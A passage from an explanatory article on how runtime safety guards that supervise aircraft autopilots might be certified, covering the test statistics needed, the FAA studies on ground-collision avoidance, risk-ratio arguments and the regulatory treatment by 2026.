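| 300,000 | None of these programs | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 |

At the X-62's rate of 14 test points in five flights, 300,000 trials would take more than 100,000 flights. One failure would raise the requirement to about 474,000 trials.

These are failure rates per emergency, whereas aviation thresholds are usually per flight hour. Converting between them depends on how often the guard has to intervene. If the autopilot approaches a limit once every 1,000 hours, meeting a threshold of 10⁻⁹ per hour requires a guard that fails at most once in a million interventions. Showing this by testing alone would take 3 million interventions without a failure. If the autopilot approaches a limit every hour, the number rises to 3 billion. Evidence that the autopilot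 rarely approaches a limit therefore lowers the reliability required of the guard.

The calculation also assumes that each trial is an independent sample of the emergencies the guard will face, which scripted tests are not. Testers choose situations they already understand, and they often repeat them with the same aircraft, software and weather. If a guard fails only in a strong tailwind, any number of runs on a calm day will miss the fault. The 14 X-62 test points came from five flights, so if the result depended mainly on the day's conditions, they would count as about five trials, with an upper bound of 45%. Even that bound would be weak evidence about conditions the team did not fly in. Changing the software after a test also weakens the evidence, because the earlier successes came from a different version.

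The case for a guard therefore also needs evidence about its design. Proofs can cover every input to an algorithm, and engineers can analyse the guard's hardware for faults that would disable several parts at once. Flight tests can check the assumptions behind that analysis. Safeguard's two live motor cuts provide almost no evidence of its failure rate, but measurements of the falls revealed an error in its distance calculation.

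### Certifying a guard as an extra safety system

A guard is easier to certify if it protects a pilot in an aircraft that is already certified. In a 2024 study for the FAA, LeClair and colleagues propose a way to certify automatic ground collision avoidance on single-engine aircraft of up to 6,000 pounds. They tested EVAA's ground-avoidance software with a commercial autopilot and automatic throttle on 53 flights totalling 61.3 hours. The software avoided terrain in re-creations of real accidents and produced few nuisance interventions, but the flights exposed critical deficiencies in it.

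In this design, the guard sends commands to a certified autopilot that limits how sharply the aircraft can manoeuvre, so a faulty guard could not drive the controls to their physical limits, though it could still command a turn towards a mountain. LeClair and colleagues argue that such a fault could be classed as "major" instead of "hazardous" or "catastrophic", provided the pilot receives a warning and can disconnect the system in time. They acknowledge that the fault could otherwise quickly become catastrophic. This is a weakness in a system meant to save unconscious pilots, who cannot disconnect it.

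Another proposal is to judge the guard by a risk ratio, as authorities do for airliners' traffic-avoidance systems. The ratio is the risk of a collision when the system is in use divided by the risk when it is not. Suppose a group of aircraft would have 100 terrain accidents without a guard. If the guard prevents 80 and causes one, 21 occur and the ratio is 0.21. An authority could reasonably accept the one additional accident to prevent 80, although it would still have to minimise the harm the guard causes.

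This reasoning does not automatically extend to an unverified autopilot. A light aircraft will fly with or without Auto GCAS, so the only comparison is between having the system and not having it. If an authority permits an unverified autopilot because of a guard, the comparison must also include the risks the autopilot adds. A guard that prevents 80% of the autopilot's accidents could still leave the aircraft more dangerous than it was without the autopilot.

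### Regulatory treatment by 2026

F3269 is an ASTM standard, not an approval by an authority. According to ASTM, there was no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial drones with such functions when the standard was written. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes the aim as a standard detailed enough for the FAA to accept monitors built to it. FAA staff have helped with that work, and one gave the 2021 edition an example in which a guard supervises an autopilot that learns in flight, with the pilot as a second fallback. The two FAA reports on light aircraft carry notices that they are not FAA policy.

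The FAA's rules for light aircraft do not rule out a guard, because since 2017 they have specified the safety outcome and let manufacturers propose the technical criteria and how to show they meet them. *A Safety Intent-Based Application of Part 23 “Pilot” and “Flightcrew” Requirements* (Cook, Dietrich and colleagues, 2025) argues that these rules can already accommodate aircraft with nobody on board. Extensive simulation and matching flight tests would replace some of a test pilot's judgements. Many of the contributors work for companies developing such aircraft, so this is an industry position, not an FAA ruling.

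Under this approach, a manufacturer could propose a guard, but the certification authority would still have to agree that the evidence is sufficient. The fallback in OLIV depends on the pilot, so for an aircraft without one, the manufacturer would have to supply a different fallback and show that it works.

In Europe, the requirements for some drone operations depend on the risk of the mission. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German study of a cargo drone that would fly low over unpopulated land, with a guard to end the flight if the drone left the permitted area. Approval is probably easier to get for such flights than for flights over cities, because ending the flight has less severe consequences. But the lower requirements depend on the guard keeping the drone away from people.

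Authorities have certified light aircraft with automatic emergency landing and systems that prevent unsafe attitudes or speeds. LeClair and colleagues cite these aircraft as precedents for letting software take over without pilot action. The aircraft are weaker precedents for relying on a guard to make an unverified autopilot acceptable, and it is unclear whether any authority has approved an aircraft on that basis.
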